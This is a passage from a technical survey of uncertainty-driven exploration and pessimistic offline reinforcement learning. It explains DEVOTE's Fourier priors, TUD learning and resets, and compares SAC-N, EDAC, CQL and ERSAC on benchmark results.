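On the four small problems that the researchers used for Bootstrapped DQN, VBE learned fastest and reached the best final performance. They ran each agent 30 times on three of the problems and 5 times on Deep Sea. RND was competitive in River Swim and Puddle World, where rewards are more frequent, but learned nothing in Mountain Car. These results use the best settings of $c$ and $k$ for each problem, which were one random function with $c=10$ in Puddle World and twenty with $c=1$ in Deep Sea. More optimism helped in River Swim and hurt in Puddle World and Mountain Car. With hand-designed features and linear value functions,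 Bootstrapped DQN was slightly better than VBE on Deep Sea.

### Atari

VBE's advantage over novelty bonuses mostly vanished on six Atari games, which the agents played for 25 million steps with three runs each. It used ten random functions, which shared their image-processing layers. To save computation, the researchers left these layers at their random starting weights and trained only the last part of each predictor.

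VBE did better than Bootstrapped DQN in all six games. It scored about the same as RND on *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Qbert* and slightly worse on *Pitfall*. On *Gravitar*, RND was far ahead at first and then fell to VBE's level, while ACB started slowly and ended above that level. No agent did well on *Private Eye*, although VBE found rewards more often than the others.

With three runs per game, small differences in score are weak evidence that one method is better than another. All agents used a bonus scale of 10, and this choice affected performance more than some of the differences between methods did. In a shorter experiment, VBE with a scale of 1 did much better on *Gravitar*, about as well as RND, but on *Pitfall* its performance dropped after 10 million steps.

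## DEVOTE: what goes wrong when value uncertainty guides exploration in larger tasks

Other deep methods based on value uncertainty have had results as uneven as VBE's. In September 2026, Diaz-Bone and colleagues traced this unevenness to three separate failures, tested a fix for each, and combined the fixes in an exploration algorithm called DEVOTE. The algorithm builds on epistemic neural networks, which let one network represent many functions.

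### One network, many value functions

An ordinary network computes one output $f_\theta(x)$ for an input $x$. An epistemic neural network also takes a random index $z$ and computes $f_\theta(x,z)$, so each value of $z$ gives a function of $x$. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) interpret the variation across $z$ as uncertainty that more data could resolve. An ensemble of $K$ networks is the special case in which $z$ is a number from 1 to $K$ that selects a member. A posterior over network weights also fits the definition.

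Their own design, the epinet, adds a small network to a large one:

$$f(x,z)=\mu(x)+\sigma^L\big(\phi(x),z\big)+\sigma^P\big(\phi(x),z\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the large base network and $\phi(x)$ is a set of its features, usually the last hidden layer. The small network has a trainable part $\sigma^L$ and a fixed prior function $\sigma^P$. The index $z$ is a vector of normally distributed random numbers. The base network runs once per input, and only the small network reruns for each new $z$. In an image classification test, an epinet with 50 hidden units made better joint predictions of several labels than an ensemble of 100 networks, although the whole model had fewer parameters than two ensemble members. Predictions for single images hardly changed.

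*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) applies this to Q-functions. The agent draws one $z$ per episode and follows $Q(s,a,z)$ throughout. Training uses the same $z$ in the prediction and the target, so each function learns from its own estimate of later values, as in Bootstrapped DQN. Of six network types, only the epinet and an ensemble with prior functions consistently solved large Deep Sea grids, and the epinet needed far less computation. The epinet was somewhat sensitive to the scale of its prior function, even though the agent set that scale from 100 random steps in each environment.

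*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since used epinets as critics for learning from fixed data. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used an epistemic network to choose which pairs of a language model's answers to submit for comparison. With fewer than 20,000 simulated human choices, the method matched a standard one that used 200,000, though part of the gain came from updating the model continuously. The network measures uncertainty about the reward for a single answer, a one-step quantity.

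DEVOTE applies the general idea without the epinet. Its index is a whole number from 1 to 8, so it uses eight random functions, much like a small ensemble with priors.

### Confidence in the gaps between data

Prior functions keep predictions varied where there are no data, but how well they do so depends on their shape. The usual choice is a small random network with ReLU units. Diaz-Bone and colleagues plotted such networks over a one-dimensional range and found they were almost straight lines. Two points determine a straight line, so when the trainable part cancels the prior function in two clusters of data, it also nearly cancels it between them, and the uncertainty there disappears.

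They replace these networks with sums of $m$ random cosine waves:

$$g(x,z)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos\big(\omega_{z,i}^\top x+b_{z,i}\big),\qquad \omega_{z,i}\sim\mathcal{N}\big(0,\ell^{-2}I\big)$$

The shifts $b_{z,i}$ are uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. Over random draws of the waves, the values at two inputs $x$ and $x'$ have correlation $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2)$. The length scale $\ell$ therefore sets how far an observation's effect reaches. With $\ell=1$, the correlation is 0.88 at a distance of 0.5, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3.

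The researchers tested the priors separately from reinforcement learning on eight standard regression datasets. They sorted each dataset by one input, removed the middle third from training and checked whether uncertainty was higher there. The table's middle column gives the probability that a badly predicted point from the gap has higher uncertainty than a point resembling the training data, so chance level is 0.5. The last column gives the correlation between uncertainty and prediction error.

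| Uncertainty estimate | Detecting the gap | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| ReLU prior | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Fourier prior, $\ell=0.25$ | 0.844 | 0.176 |
| Fourier prior, $\ell=0.5$ | 0.802 | 0.191 |

The Fourier prior was clearly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the plain ensemble was better at ranking errors. One likely reason is that the uncertainty from the two kinds of prior did not depend on the labels. A network learned to cancel the prior function at the training inputs, and the remainder counted as uncertainty. RND uses the same principle with a different random function, and both measure how familiar an input is rather than how hard its label is to predict. On artificial data the Fourier prior did better on both measures, but those data came from a random function with the same type of correlation as the prior.

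### How the prior function leaks into the reward

The next failure arises when a network with a prior function learns by TD. Write the Q-function as $Q=f_\theta+g$, with a trainable part $f_\theta$ and a fixed part $g$. With the fixed terms next to the reward, the TD loss for one transition and one index is

$$\Big(\big[\,r+\gamma\,g(s',a',z)-g(s,a,z)\,\big]+\gamma f_{\bar\theta}(s',a',z)-f_\theta(s,a,z)\Big)^2$$

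As in Bootstrapped DQN, the random terms in the square brackets cancel along a path once training has converged. Before then, the network has to fit these terms from limited data, and its errors spread to other states.

The leak grows as the prior function varies more from one state to the next. Suppose $g$ has standard deviation 1 and $\gamma=0.99$. If one step in the environment covers a tenth of the length scale, the random part of the reward has a standard deviation of 0.10. If it covers the whole length scale, the standard deviation rises to 0.88, which could easily exceed the real reward. Shortening the length scale to keep uncertainty high between data points therefore makes the values harder to learn.

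The remedy, which Diaz-Bone and colleagues call temporal uncertainty difference (TUD) learning, splits the Q-function into four parts:

$$Q(s,a,z)=b(s,a)+h(s,a,z)+\underbrace{c(s,a,z)+g(s,a,z)}_{e(s,a,z)}$$

The base network $b$ learns the ordinary value, the corrector $c$ learns to cancel $g$, and $h$ learns the future sum of the residuals $e$ that the corrector leaves behind. Each has its own loss, with bars marking lagging copies:

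$$\mathcal{L}_b=\big(r+\gamma\,\bar b(s',a')-b(s,a)\big)^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_c=\big(c(s,a,z)+g(s,a,z)\big)^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_h=\big(\gamma\,(\bar e+\bar h)(s',a',z)-h(s,a,z)\big)^2$$

The original TD loss equals the sum of these three plus products of the different errors. These products let an error in one part cancel an error in another. For example, if $b$ is too high by 1 and $h$ is too low by 1 for every index, the total is unchanged and the original loss corrects neither. TUD learning drops the products, so the reward trains only $b$ and the prior function no longer affects it.

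If training converges, the part that depends on $z$ is itself a value function:

$$(h+e)(s,a,z)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e(s,a,z)+\gamma\,e(s',a',z)+\gamma^2e(s'',a'',z)+\cdots\big]$$

In the corridor from the first section, $e$ is zero along the familiar steps and random at the unopened door. If its standard deviation at the door is 1, the spread at the entrance is 0.73, as it should be. Wherever the data have driven $e$ to zero, this is the same recursion that the UVU error follows. Once training is complete, neither the spread nor the UVU error reflects how often the agent has tried an action.

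The researchers isolated the effect of TUD learning by freezing a partly trained policy and training only the critics for two million steps, with three seeds and five length scales. They compared the predicted values with returns from repeated runs of the policy. On a cart-pole task, TUD learning was better than ordinary TD at every length scale, both at giving rarely visited states high uncertainty and at matching uncertainty to error. Ordinary TD produced nearly the same uncertainty everywhere. On Cheetah, a simulated running robot, TUD learning was better on both measures only at length scales of 2.5 and above. Ordinary TD greatly overestimated values at short length scales, as expected if the leak is larger there. Neither method predicted values well in some of the rarely visited regions.

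### Networks that stop adapting

An agent's objective changes as it explores, because once it has visited a region, the corrector cancels the prior function there and the agent has to go elsewhere. Deep networks often get worse at learning new objectives as training goes on, a problem known as loss of plasticity.

In an extreme test, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022, *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) updated an agent 100,000 times on its first 100 data points before training it normally. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new transitions. They also found that a fresh agent learned quickly from data a failing agent had collected, so the problem was the trained network rather than the data. Their remedy was to periodically reset the last layers, or the whole network, to random weights while keeping the stored data.

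One symptom of lost plasticity is a growing share of dormant neurons. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts a neuron as dormant if its average activation, divided by the average for its layer, is below a small threshold. In DQN agents playing Atari games, this share rose steadily during training. *AltNet* (2025) calls the underlying cause of plasticity loss unknown, and Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, find no consensus on it and counterexamples to many proposed explanations. They show that, in PPO agents with normally distributed actions, gradients and the curvature of the loss can grow without limit as the randomness of the actions shrinks to zero. DEVOTE uses a different training algorithm, so this may not explain what goes wrong there.

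Diaz-Bone and colleagues use partial resets, which at fixed intervals mix the current weights $\theta$ with new random ones $\theta_0$:

$$\theta\leftarrow(1-\lambda)\,\theta+\lambda\,\theta_0$$

They reset only $h$ and the network that chooses exploratory actions. The base network $b$ keeps what it has learned about the task.

They tested this in a U-shaped maze without rewards, with five seeds and five reset strengths from 0 to 0.75. With stronger resets, the agent visited more of the maze and had fewer dormant neurons. In two example runs, both agents had explored the area around the start after 250,000 steps. By 500,000 steps, the agent with $\lambda=0.5$ had moved into the other corridor, while the agent without resets was still near the start.

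Dormant neurons do not fully explain why resets help, because a moderate reset strength removed nearly all of them and the agent still explored too little. Resets also change behaviour directly, since a policy with half-random weights acts differently for a while, which may itself help an agent get out of a corridor. The experiment is stronger evidence that resets help than that lost plasticity is the whole problem.

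### The complete agent and its results

DEVOTE has two policies. One maximises the base value $b$ and serves as the agent's best answer to the task. The other collects all the data and maximises an optimistic value:

$$\frac{b(s,a)}{S}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[h(s,a,z)+|e(s,a,z)|\big]$$

The scale $S$ is a running estimate of the range of $b$, which makes it possible to keep $\beta=1$ in every environment. As in the RND agents of Burda and colleagues, reward and novelty have separate value estimates. The complete agent also changes what $h$ learns. Its target now contains the absolute residual:

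$$y_h=\gamma\big(|\bar e|+\bar h\big)(s',a',z)$$

The main experiments compare DEVOTE with four other agents over five seeds. All use soft actor-critic (SAC), and one is SAC alone, which explores only by keeping its actions somewhat random. The other three are RND, Thompson sampling with an ensemble and prior functions, and SOMBRL (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025).

SOMBRL learns a model that predicts the next state and estimates the uncertainty $\sigma(s,a)$ of each prediction. It plans with the average prediction and adds a bonus of $\lambda\lVert\sigma(s,a)\rVert$ to the reward at every step. On a real remote-controlled car with rare rewards, it learned a parking manoeuvre within 20 episodes, while the same method without the bonus succeeded in only one of five attempts. Diaz-Bone and colleagues kept SOMBRL's bonus but trained its policy on real transitions instead of ones generated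 by the model, so their results do not show how well the original method would have performed.

Three environments had no reward, and the researchers measured how many different states the agent reached. These were Deep Sea with 50 rows, a spiral maze called PointMaze, and Cheetah, where they counted combinations of horizontal and vertical speed. They also removed DEVOTE's components one at a time.

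| Environment | DEVOTE against the other agents | Effect of the components |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea | matched the best of them | TUD learning helped; the type of prior mattered little |
| PointMaze | highest coverage | all helped, resets most |
| Cheetah | highest coverage | all helped, resets less than the prior and the TUD losses |

The type of prior matters little on Deep Sea because each cell has a separate input, so almost any random function can distinguish them. In the spiral, the unexplored region keeps moving and the policy has to keep changing direction, which may be why resets matter most there.

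Among the other agents, RND did better than plain SAC on Deep Sea and Cheetah but failed in PointMaze. Thompson sampling did well in PointMaze but helped little elsewhere. SOMBRL improved on SAC in all three environments. Measuring coverage puts Thompson sampling at a disadvantage, because the method explores only while its value functions disagree about where the reward is. Once they agree that there is none, it has no incentive to visit the remaining states.

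In the other two environments, a reward that helps at first leads the agent into a dead end. AntMaze rewards a four-legged robot for moving towards a goal, but a wall blocks the direct route, and the detour involves moving away from the goal. In PickAndPlace, a robot arm starts out holding a cube and earns more reward the higher it lifts the cube, up to 15 cm. The target is 30 cm high and about 68 cm to the side, and the lifting reward doesn't indicate its direction. Both tasks give a large one-time reward for reaching the goal.

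DEVOTE earned the highest return in both AntMaze and PickAndPlace after 40 million steps, and it reached the goals sooner than the other methods. RND also solved AntMaze and eventually covered the whole maze, but in PickAndPlace it moved the cube through fewer positions than plain SAC did. DEVOTE's advantage over RND was therefore mainly speed in AntMaze, and it was larger in PickAndPlace.

These results depend on a length scale, which the researchers chose separately for each environment by comparing exploration performance at four values. The shortest, 1, worked best in PointMaze, and the longest, 7.5, worked best in Cheetah. With a short length scale, the prior function varies rapidly and is hard to cancel in Cheetah's 17-dimensional states, so familiar states would keep looking new. The researchers report no comparable tuning for the other agents, and repeating the search in a new environment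 would take many steps.

### Value uncertainty or reachable novelty?

The change from signed to absolute residuals looks small, but it changes what the agent estimates. With signed residuals, each index gives a different value function, and the spread between them is an estimate of value uncertainty. With absolute residuals, the average over indices satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[h+|e|\big](s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[n(s,a)+\gamma\,n(s',a')+\gamma^2n(s'',a'')+\cdots\big],\qquad n=\mathbb{E}_z|e|$$

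This is the discounted sum of a one-step novelty bonus $n$, the quantity $B^\pi$ from the first section. It no longer matters which residuals belong to the same index, so a single network trained on the average bonus would in principle learn the same quantity. Diaz-Bone and colleagues call this quantity an estimate of reachable novelty and describe RND as a simple instance of the same mechanism.

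The factor of $\sqrt H$ from the section on the uncertainty Bellman equation therefore appears here too. On a path of 100 unfamiliar states with independent, normal residuals of standard deviation 1 and no discount, the signed sum has a standard deviation of 10, while the absolute residuals add up to about 80 on average. For a single unfamiliar state, the two figures are 1 and 0.80. An agent that uses absolute residuals therefore prefers long unfamiliar stretches to single unfamiliar states much more strongly than one that uses signed residuals. The exaggeration is smaller if the prior function is smooth, because neighbouring states then have similar residuals.

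Sukhija and colleagues give a theoretical argument for adding magnitudes. An error in predicting one next state can change the return by only a limited amount, and in the worst case the errors along a path all change it in the same direction, so their magnitudes add. They prove that, with a large enough $\lambda$, with high probability the return in the average model plus the summed bonus is at least the true return for every policy at once. The proof assumes continuous dynamics, bounded rewards and a model whose uncertainty reliably covers its errors. The resulting regret bound is weaker than that of a more elaborate optimistic algorithm. In practice, $\lambda$ is tuned.

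The result shows that a sum of magnitudes can be a valid upper bound on value, but it doesn't apply to DEVOTE. SOMBRL's bonus measures uncertainty about where an action leads, whereas DEVOTE's residual measures how closely a network has matched a random function. The network's loss uses neither rewards nor next states, so the residual can stay large in a region that the agent has little reason to visit, such as one where every action obviously leads to the same low reward.

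Removing the absolute values brought DEVOTE closer to measuring value uncertainty but made exploration worse in PointMaze and Cheetah. Noisier estimates may be part of the reason. With only eight indices, the estimated spread of the signed sums has a typical error of about 25%, however long the path is. Errors in the average magnitude partly cancel along a path, so its typical error is about 3% for the 100 independent states. Summed novelty also encourages visiting many new states, which is what coverage measures.

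DEVOTE is therefore best understood as a well-engineered novelty bonus that grew out of work on value uncertainty. Its advantage over RND does not show that value uncertainty is the better signal, because the two agents differ in several other ways. DEVOTE's residual depends on the action as well as the state, and the agent adds it directly when choosing an action, so even an untried action gets a bonus. In GoToDoor, a similar addition took RND from worse than random to strong performance. DEVOTE also has Fourier priors and resets. Comparing DEVOTE with an RND agent that has all of these features would be more informative.

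Diaz-Bone and colleagues offer no guarantee that the uncertainty is accurate or that exploration is efficient. In all their experiments, the agent receives a compact description of the state, such as positions and speeds, rather than camera images. The Fourier prior treats states as similar when their inputs are close in ordinary distance. This is reasonable for positions in a maze, but two images can differ in thousands of pixels and still show nearly the same situation.

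## SAC-N and EDAC: avoiding untested actions when learning from fixed data

If an exploring agent such as DEVOTE overrates an action it has never tried, it will try the action and correct its estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has to find a good policy from a fixed set of recorded transitions, for example from hospital records or human driving, without acting. It therefore can't correct its errors about untried actions, and these errors do harm because the agent favors actions with high estimated values, including those it overrates.

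Suppose a state offers one familiar action worth 1 and ten untried actions worth 0. The critic's estimates for the untried actions contain independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten has a mean of 1.54 and an 82% chance of exceeding 1, in which case the agent chooses a worthless action over the familiar one.

*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) describes how TD learning spreads such errors. The learned policy picks the next action $a'$ in the target, so $a'$ may not be in the data. If the critic overestimates the value of $a'$, the error passes to the value of the recorded action and to the values of earlier states.

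*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) trained the standard SAC algorithm on recordings of expert policies controlling three simulated robots. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, SAC averaged 0.2, while behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, averaged 103.

### Why subtracting uncertainty helps

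More data do not necessarily solve the problem. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses once between two actions with mean rewards of 1 and 0, each with normal noise of variance 1. The data contain the better action $N-1$ times and the worse one once. An agent that picks the action with the higher average reward is wrong at least 7.5% of the time, however large $N$ is. For very large $N$, the figure is about 16%, the chance that the worse action's single recorded reward exceeds 1.

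A pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty that depends on the number of tries $N_a$:

$$a=\arg\max_a\Big[\bar r_a-\sqrt{\tfrac{2\log(4A/\delta)}{N_a}}\,\Big]$$

Here $\bar r_a$ is the average reward, $A$ the number of actions and $\delta$ the acceptable probability of failure. With $\delta=0.1$, the penalty is 0.09 for the better action, tried 1,000 times, and 2.96 for the worse action, tried once. The worse action is chosen only if its single reward is about 3.9 or more, which happens less than once in 10,000 times.

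With enough data, the loss from this rule is at most of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $C^*$ is one divided by the best action's share of the data. In sequential problems, $C^*$ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair occurs in the data. For $S$ states, pessimistic planning comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's value after about $SC^*/\big((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2\big)$ transitions, and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The data therefore need to cover only the state-action pairs that the best policy visits. If $C^*$ is close to 1, the data resemble an expert's behaviour, and imitation may be enough.

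Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show where the benefit comes from. Let $\iota_h$ be the correct Bellman update of the agent's value estimates at step $h$ minus the agent's own Q-value. It is negative where the agent is too optimistic. If the learned policy $\hat\pi$ always takes the action with the highest estimate, its loss compared with the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

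$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\leq\;-\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]+\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]$$

The first sum follows the learned policy's path. The agent chose that path using the same data that produced its errors, so it tends to pass through overrated actions, an effect Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation. If the agent subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h$ at least as large as the error in its update, then $\iota_h$ lies between 0 and $2\Gamma_h$. The first sum can then no longer add to the loss, which is at most $2\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Gamma_h]$. This bound depends only on uncertainty along the best policy's path. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that recorded actions also differ in uncertainty, so a greedy agent will favour overrated actions among these too.

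These proofs do not need a separate estimate of value uncertainty. The penalty reflects uncertainty about a single step, and the Bellman update carries it back to earlier steps, as it does with a novelty bonus, which has the opposite sign. Values still help to set the penalty's size. With a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ alone, the agent generally needs more data than necessary. Chen and colleagues get the optimal rate with a main term of $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(V)/N(s,a)}$, where the variance measures how much the values of the possible next states differ. This term vanishes if those values are all equal, much like the tighter local term in the uncertainty Bellman equation. Their analysis assumes independent samples, known rewards and a table of states where the agent can count visits.

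### The lowest of many estimates

SAC usually trains two critics and puts the lower of their estimates in the target to counter overestimation. An and colleagues found that this precaution is enough for offline learning if the number of critics is much larger. Their algorithm, SAC-N, uses the target

$$y=r+\gamma\Big(\min_{j=1,\dots,N}Q_{\bar\theta_j}(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\Big),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

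The term with $\alpha$ is SAC's usual reward for keeping actions random. The policy is also trained to maximise the lowest estimate. All $N$ critics learn from the same target, a choice the next section examines.

Taking the minimum is a form of pessimism. If the estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their expected minimum is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_j Q_j\big]=m-c_N\,\sigma,\qquad c_2=0.56,\quad c_{10}=1.54,\quad c_{100}=2.51$$

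Adding critics therefore increases the penalty, as raising $\beta$ does in $\hat Q-\beta\sigma_Q$, but very slowly. Doubling the penalty given by ten critics takes more than 500 critics. Real critics also share some errors, which makes the penalty smaller. If the errors of any two critics have a correlation of 0.9, the expected minimum of 100 critics is only 0.79 standard deviations below the mean.

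An and colleagues checked that the penalty falls on untested actions. They trained ten critics on recordings of a mediocre policy for HalfCheetah, one of the three robots, and measured the gap between the average and the lowest estimate. The gap was much larger for random actions than for recorded ones, and the difference increased with the number of critics.

On Hopper, a one-legged robot, SAC-N needed up to 500 critics to learn reliably. An and colleagues attribute this to critics that change in the same way as the action changes. Suppose all critics agree on the value of a recorded action $a$, and let $g_j=\nabla_aQ_j(s,a)$ be the gradient of critic $j$ with respect to the action. A small step of length $k$ in direction $w$ changes that critic's estimate by about $k\,w^\top g_j$, so

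$$\mathrm{Var}_j\big(Q_j(s,a+kw)\big)\approx k^2\,w^\top\mathrm{Var}_j(g_j)\,w$$

If the gradients agree in some direction, the variance there is close to zero, and so is the penalty. Suppose two critics have gradients $(0.98,\,0.17)$ and $(0.98,\,-0.17)$. For a step of 0.5 in the first direction, both predict a gain of 0.49, so their minimum is also 0.49. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage the policy from taking this step, although no data support the prediction.

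### Making the critics disagree

Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic (EDAC) adds a term to the critics' loss that pushes their gradients apart at the recorded actions:

$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{g_i^\top g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and $-1$ if they point in opposite directions. With $\eta=0$, EDAC is the same as SAC-N.

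The sum is smallest when the gradients, scaled to unit length, cancel out. In that case, for any direction away from the recorded action, at least one critic predicts no gain. The minimum then never rewards a small departure from the data. A very large $\eta$ would therefore turn EDAC into a method for staying close to recorded behaviour, at least for small steps. The Hopper results with 50 critics fit this interpretation:

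| Source of the Hopper data | $\eta=0$ | $\eta=1$ | $\eta=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert policy | 2.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |
| Mediocre policy | 7.3 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| Training history of the mediocre policy | 100.9 | 101.0 | 20.6 |
| Random policy | 25.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |

Without the extra term, 50 critics fail even on expert data. Making the term too strong does no harm on expert data, where imitation works, but it hurts when the agent has to do better than the policies that generated the data.

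Making the critics disagree more about all actions does not work. An and colleagues also tried rewarding variance in the value estimates themselves, using expert data for Walker2d, a two-legged robot. The best return was 511, against 5,236 for EDAC. This variant raised disagreement about recorded actions almost as much as about random ones. With EDAC, the standard deviation of the estimates was 1.2 for recorded actions and 10.5 for random ones, and the policy learns which actions to avoid from this difference.

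### Results on D4RL

The main experiments used six kinds of data for each of the three robots, with four random seeds. The primary comparison was with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of unrecorded actions without measuring uncertainty. The table averages the scores over the three robots.

| Source of the data | Behaviour cloning | SAC, 2 critics | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
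| Random policy | 2.4 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 27.0 | 23.4 |
| Mediocre policy | 56.1 | 18.6 | 62.8 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Training history of the mediocre policy | 24.8 | 2.6 | 69.5 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Training history of the expert | 50.5 | 51.9 | 91.0 | 94.0 | 96.6 |
| Mediocre and expert policies | 62.7 | 10.3 | 100.3 | 111.3 | 110.6 |
| Expert policy | 102.7 | 0.2 | 104.4 | 107.6 | 110.7 |
| All | 49.9 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 84.5 | 85.2 |

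SAC-N and EDAC gained most over CQL on data from mediocre policies. They also chose actions further from the recorded ones than CQL did. This supports the argument that measuring uncertainty lets an agent use untried actions when all its critics estimate a high value for them. Adding critics to CQL did not produce the same gain, and its score on mediocre Hopper data fell from 61.9 with two critics to 43.7 with 100.

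EDAC's main advantage over SAC-N is that it needs fewer critics. On Hopper, SAC-N used 200 to 500. EDAC used 50 in the main runs, and An and colleagues report that fewer were enough for a similar score. The critics are small networks that run in parallel on one graphics card, so even 500 critics increased SAC's training time only from 21 to 44 seconds per thousand steps. EDAC took 31 seconds and CQL took 38. Memory use differed more, with SAC-N using 5.1 GB for 500 critics and EDAC using 1.8 GB.

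The comparison with CQL has weaknesses. An and colleagues chose the ensemble size separately for each robot, and sometimes for each dataset, but after a small search used the same CQL settings on most datasets. Their CQL scores also differ greatly from the published ones, which used an earlier version of the data. On Hopper data from a mediocre policy, CQL scored 61.9 instead of 86.6, and on that policy's training history it scored 86.3 instead of 48.6. Someone who has only recordings also cannot choose $N$ or $\eta$ by comparing scores in the environment.

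A second set of tasks used a simulated robotic hand with 24 joints. When the data consisted of 25 human demonstrations of turning a pen, SAC-N scored 9.5, behaviour cloning 25.8, CQL 35.2 and EDAC 52.1. EDAC needed $\eta=1{,}000$ on this task, compared with at most 5 for the other robots. On the hand's other tasks, which included hammering a nail and moving a ball, every method scored close to zero, except that EDAC scored about 10 at opening a door.

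### Staying near the data without measuring uncertainty

CQL adds a term to the TD loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}}$ that lowers the values of actions the critic currently rates highly and raises the values of recorded ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}}+\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\mu$ is a policy that favours actions with high Q-values. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns values using only recorded actions. It estimates a state's value with a regression that penalises underestimates more than overestimates, so the better actions recorded in that state count for more. TD3+BC is the actor-critic algorithm TD3 with an added penalty for the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. ReBRAC later combined this penalty with an older framework for staying close to recorded behaviour.

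The best argument for keeping the policy near the data is that this does not depend on critics disagreeing where their value estimates are wrong. If all the critics in an ensemble make the same mistake, it does not show up as disagreement. On expert Hopper data, SAC-N with 50 critics scored 2.3, while behaviour cloning, which has no critic, scored 107.7. Staying near the data also works with one or two critics. The drawback is that the agent may reject a good action only because it is missing from the data, and if the data come from a mediocre policy, that can rule out most of the possible improvement.

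In practice the two approaches overlap. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that TD3+BC, like CQL, SAC-N and EDAC, uses the minimum over its critics. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* combines an uncertainty penalty with an imitation term that fades during training. Zhang and colleagues modify TD3+BC and Diffusion-QL, another method that stays close to the data. They shift the policy's action slightly in the direction that raises the lower of two critics' estimates, which equals the mean of the two minus half the difference between them. The shift shrinks to zero during training. They report that it improves both algorithms on D4RL.

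A fair test would tune both groups of methods equally well on the same data. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) is large enough, with full searches for behaviour cloning and CQL on 114 datasets and for IQL and ReBRAC on 57, but it did not tune SAC-N or EDAC. It also trained CQL, IQL and ReBRAC for 500,000 steps on continuous tasks, by which point scores had levelled off in trial runs, whereas An and colleagues trained for 3 million. Its results therefore can't be combined with the scores for SAC-N and EDAC.

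### From separate minimums to plausible value vectors

SAC-N takes the lowest critic estimate for each action separately. Suppose one critic values two actions at 1 and 0, and another values them at 0 and 1. Choosing between the actions at random is worth 0.5 under either critic, but SAC-N values it at 0. Successor Uncertainties addressed the same problem in exploration.

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* addresses this with an algorithm called ERSAC, for tasks with a limited set of actions. At each next state it builds a set $\mathcal{U}(s')$ of plausible value vectors, each containing one value for every action, and evaluates the policy under the worst of them. Leaving out the term for random actions, the target is

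$$y=r+\gamma\min_{q\in\mathcal{U}(s')}\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,q(a')$$

If the set contains every combination of values between the critics' lowest and highest estimates, ERSAC is the same as SAC-N. If it contains only the critics' own vectors and mixtures of them, the target uses the single critic that gives the policy the lowest value, which is 0.5 in the example. A third version draws an ellipsoid around the mean vector $\hat\mu$, using the covariance $\hat\Sigma$ between the values of different actions. The worst case is then

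$$\pi^\top\hat\mu-\Upsilon\sqrt{\pi^\top\hat\Sigma\,\pi}$$

where $\Upsilon$ sets the size of the ellipsoid. The square root is the standard deviation of the policy's value in that state, so this is the pessimistic rule from the first section applied to the whole policy.

The ellipsoid gives random policies a smaller penalty than deterministic ones. With four actions, independent normal errors of standard deviation 1 and a 90% ellipsoid, the penalty is 2.79 for a policy that always takes the same action and 1.39 for one that chooses evenly among all four. SAC-N with 100 critics subtracts 2.51 in both cases. In the experiments, SAC-N's policies became deterministic sooner, which the paper links to settling on poor actions.

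The benchmark uses data from cautious, neutral and reckless policies. In one task, a machine passes through ten states of wear, and the policy decides when to replace it. The cautious policy replaces it from the sixth state on, the neutral one from the seventh and the reckless one from the ninth. Even a long run of the cautious policy therefore produces little data about badly worn machines, and that data comes from the 10% of its actions that are random.

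The amount of data mattered more than which kind of policy collected it. For the ensemble version with a 90% ellipsoid, average scores in each of four tasks differed by at most four points between the three kinds of policy. The next table shows two of these tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, with scores averaged over the three kinds of policy.

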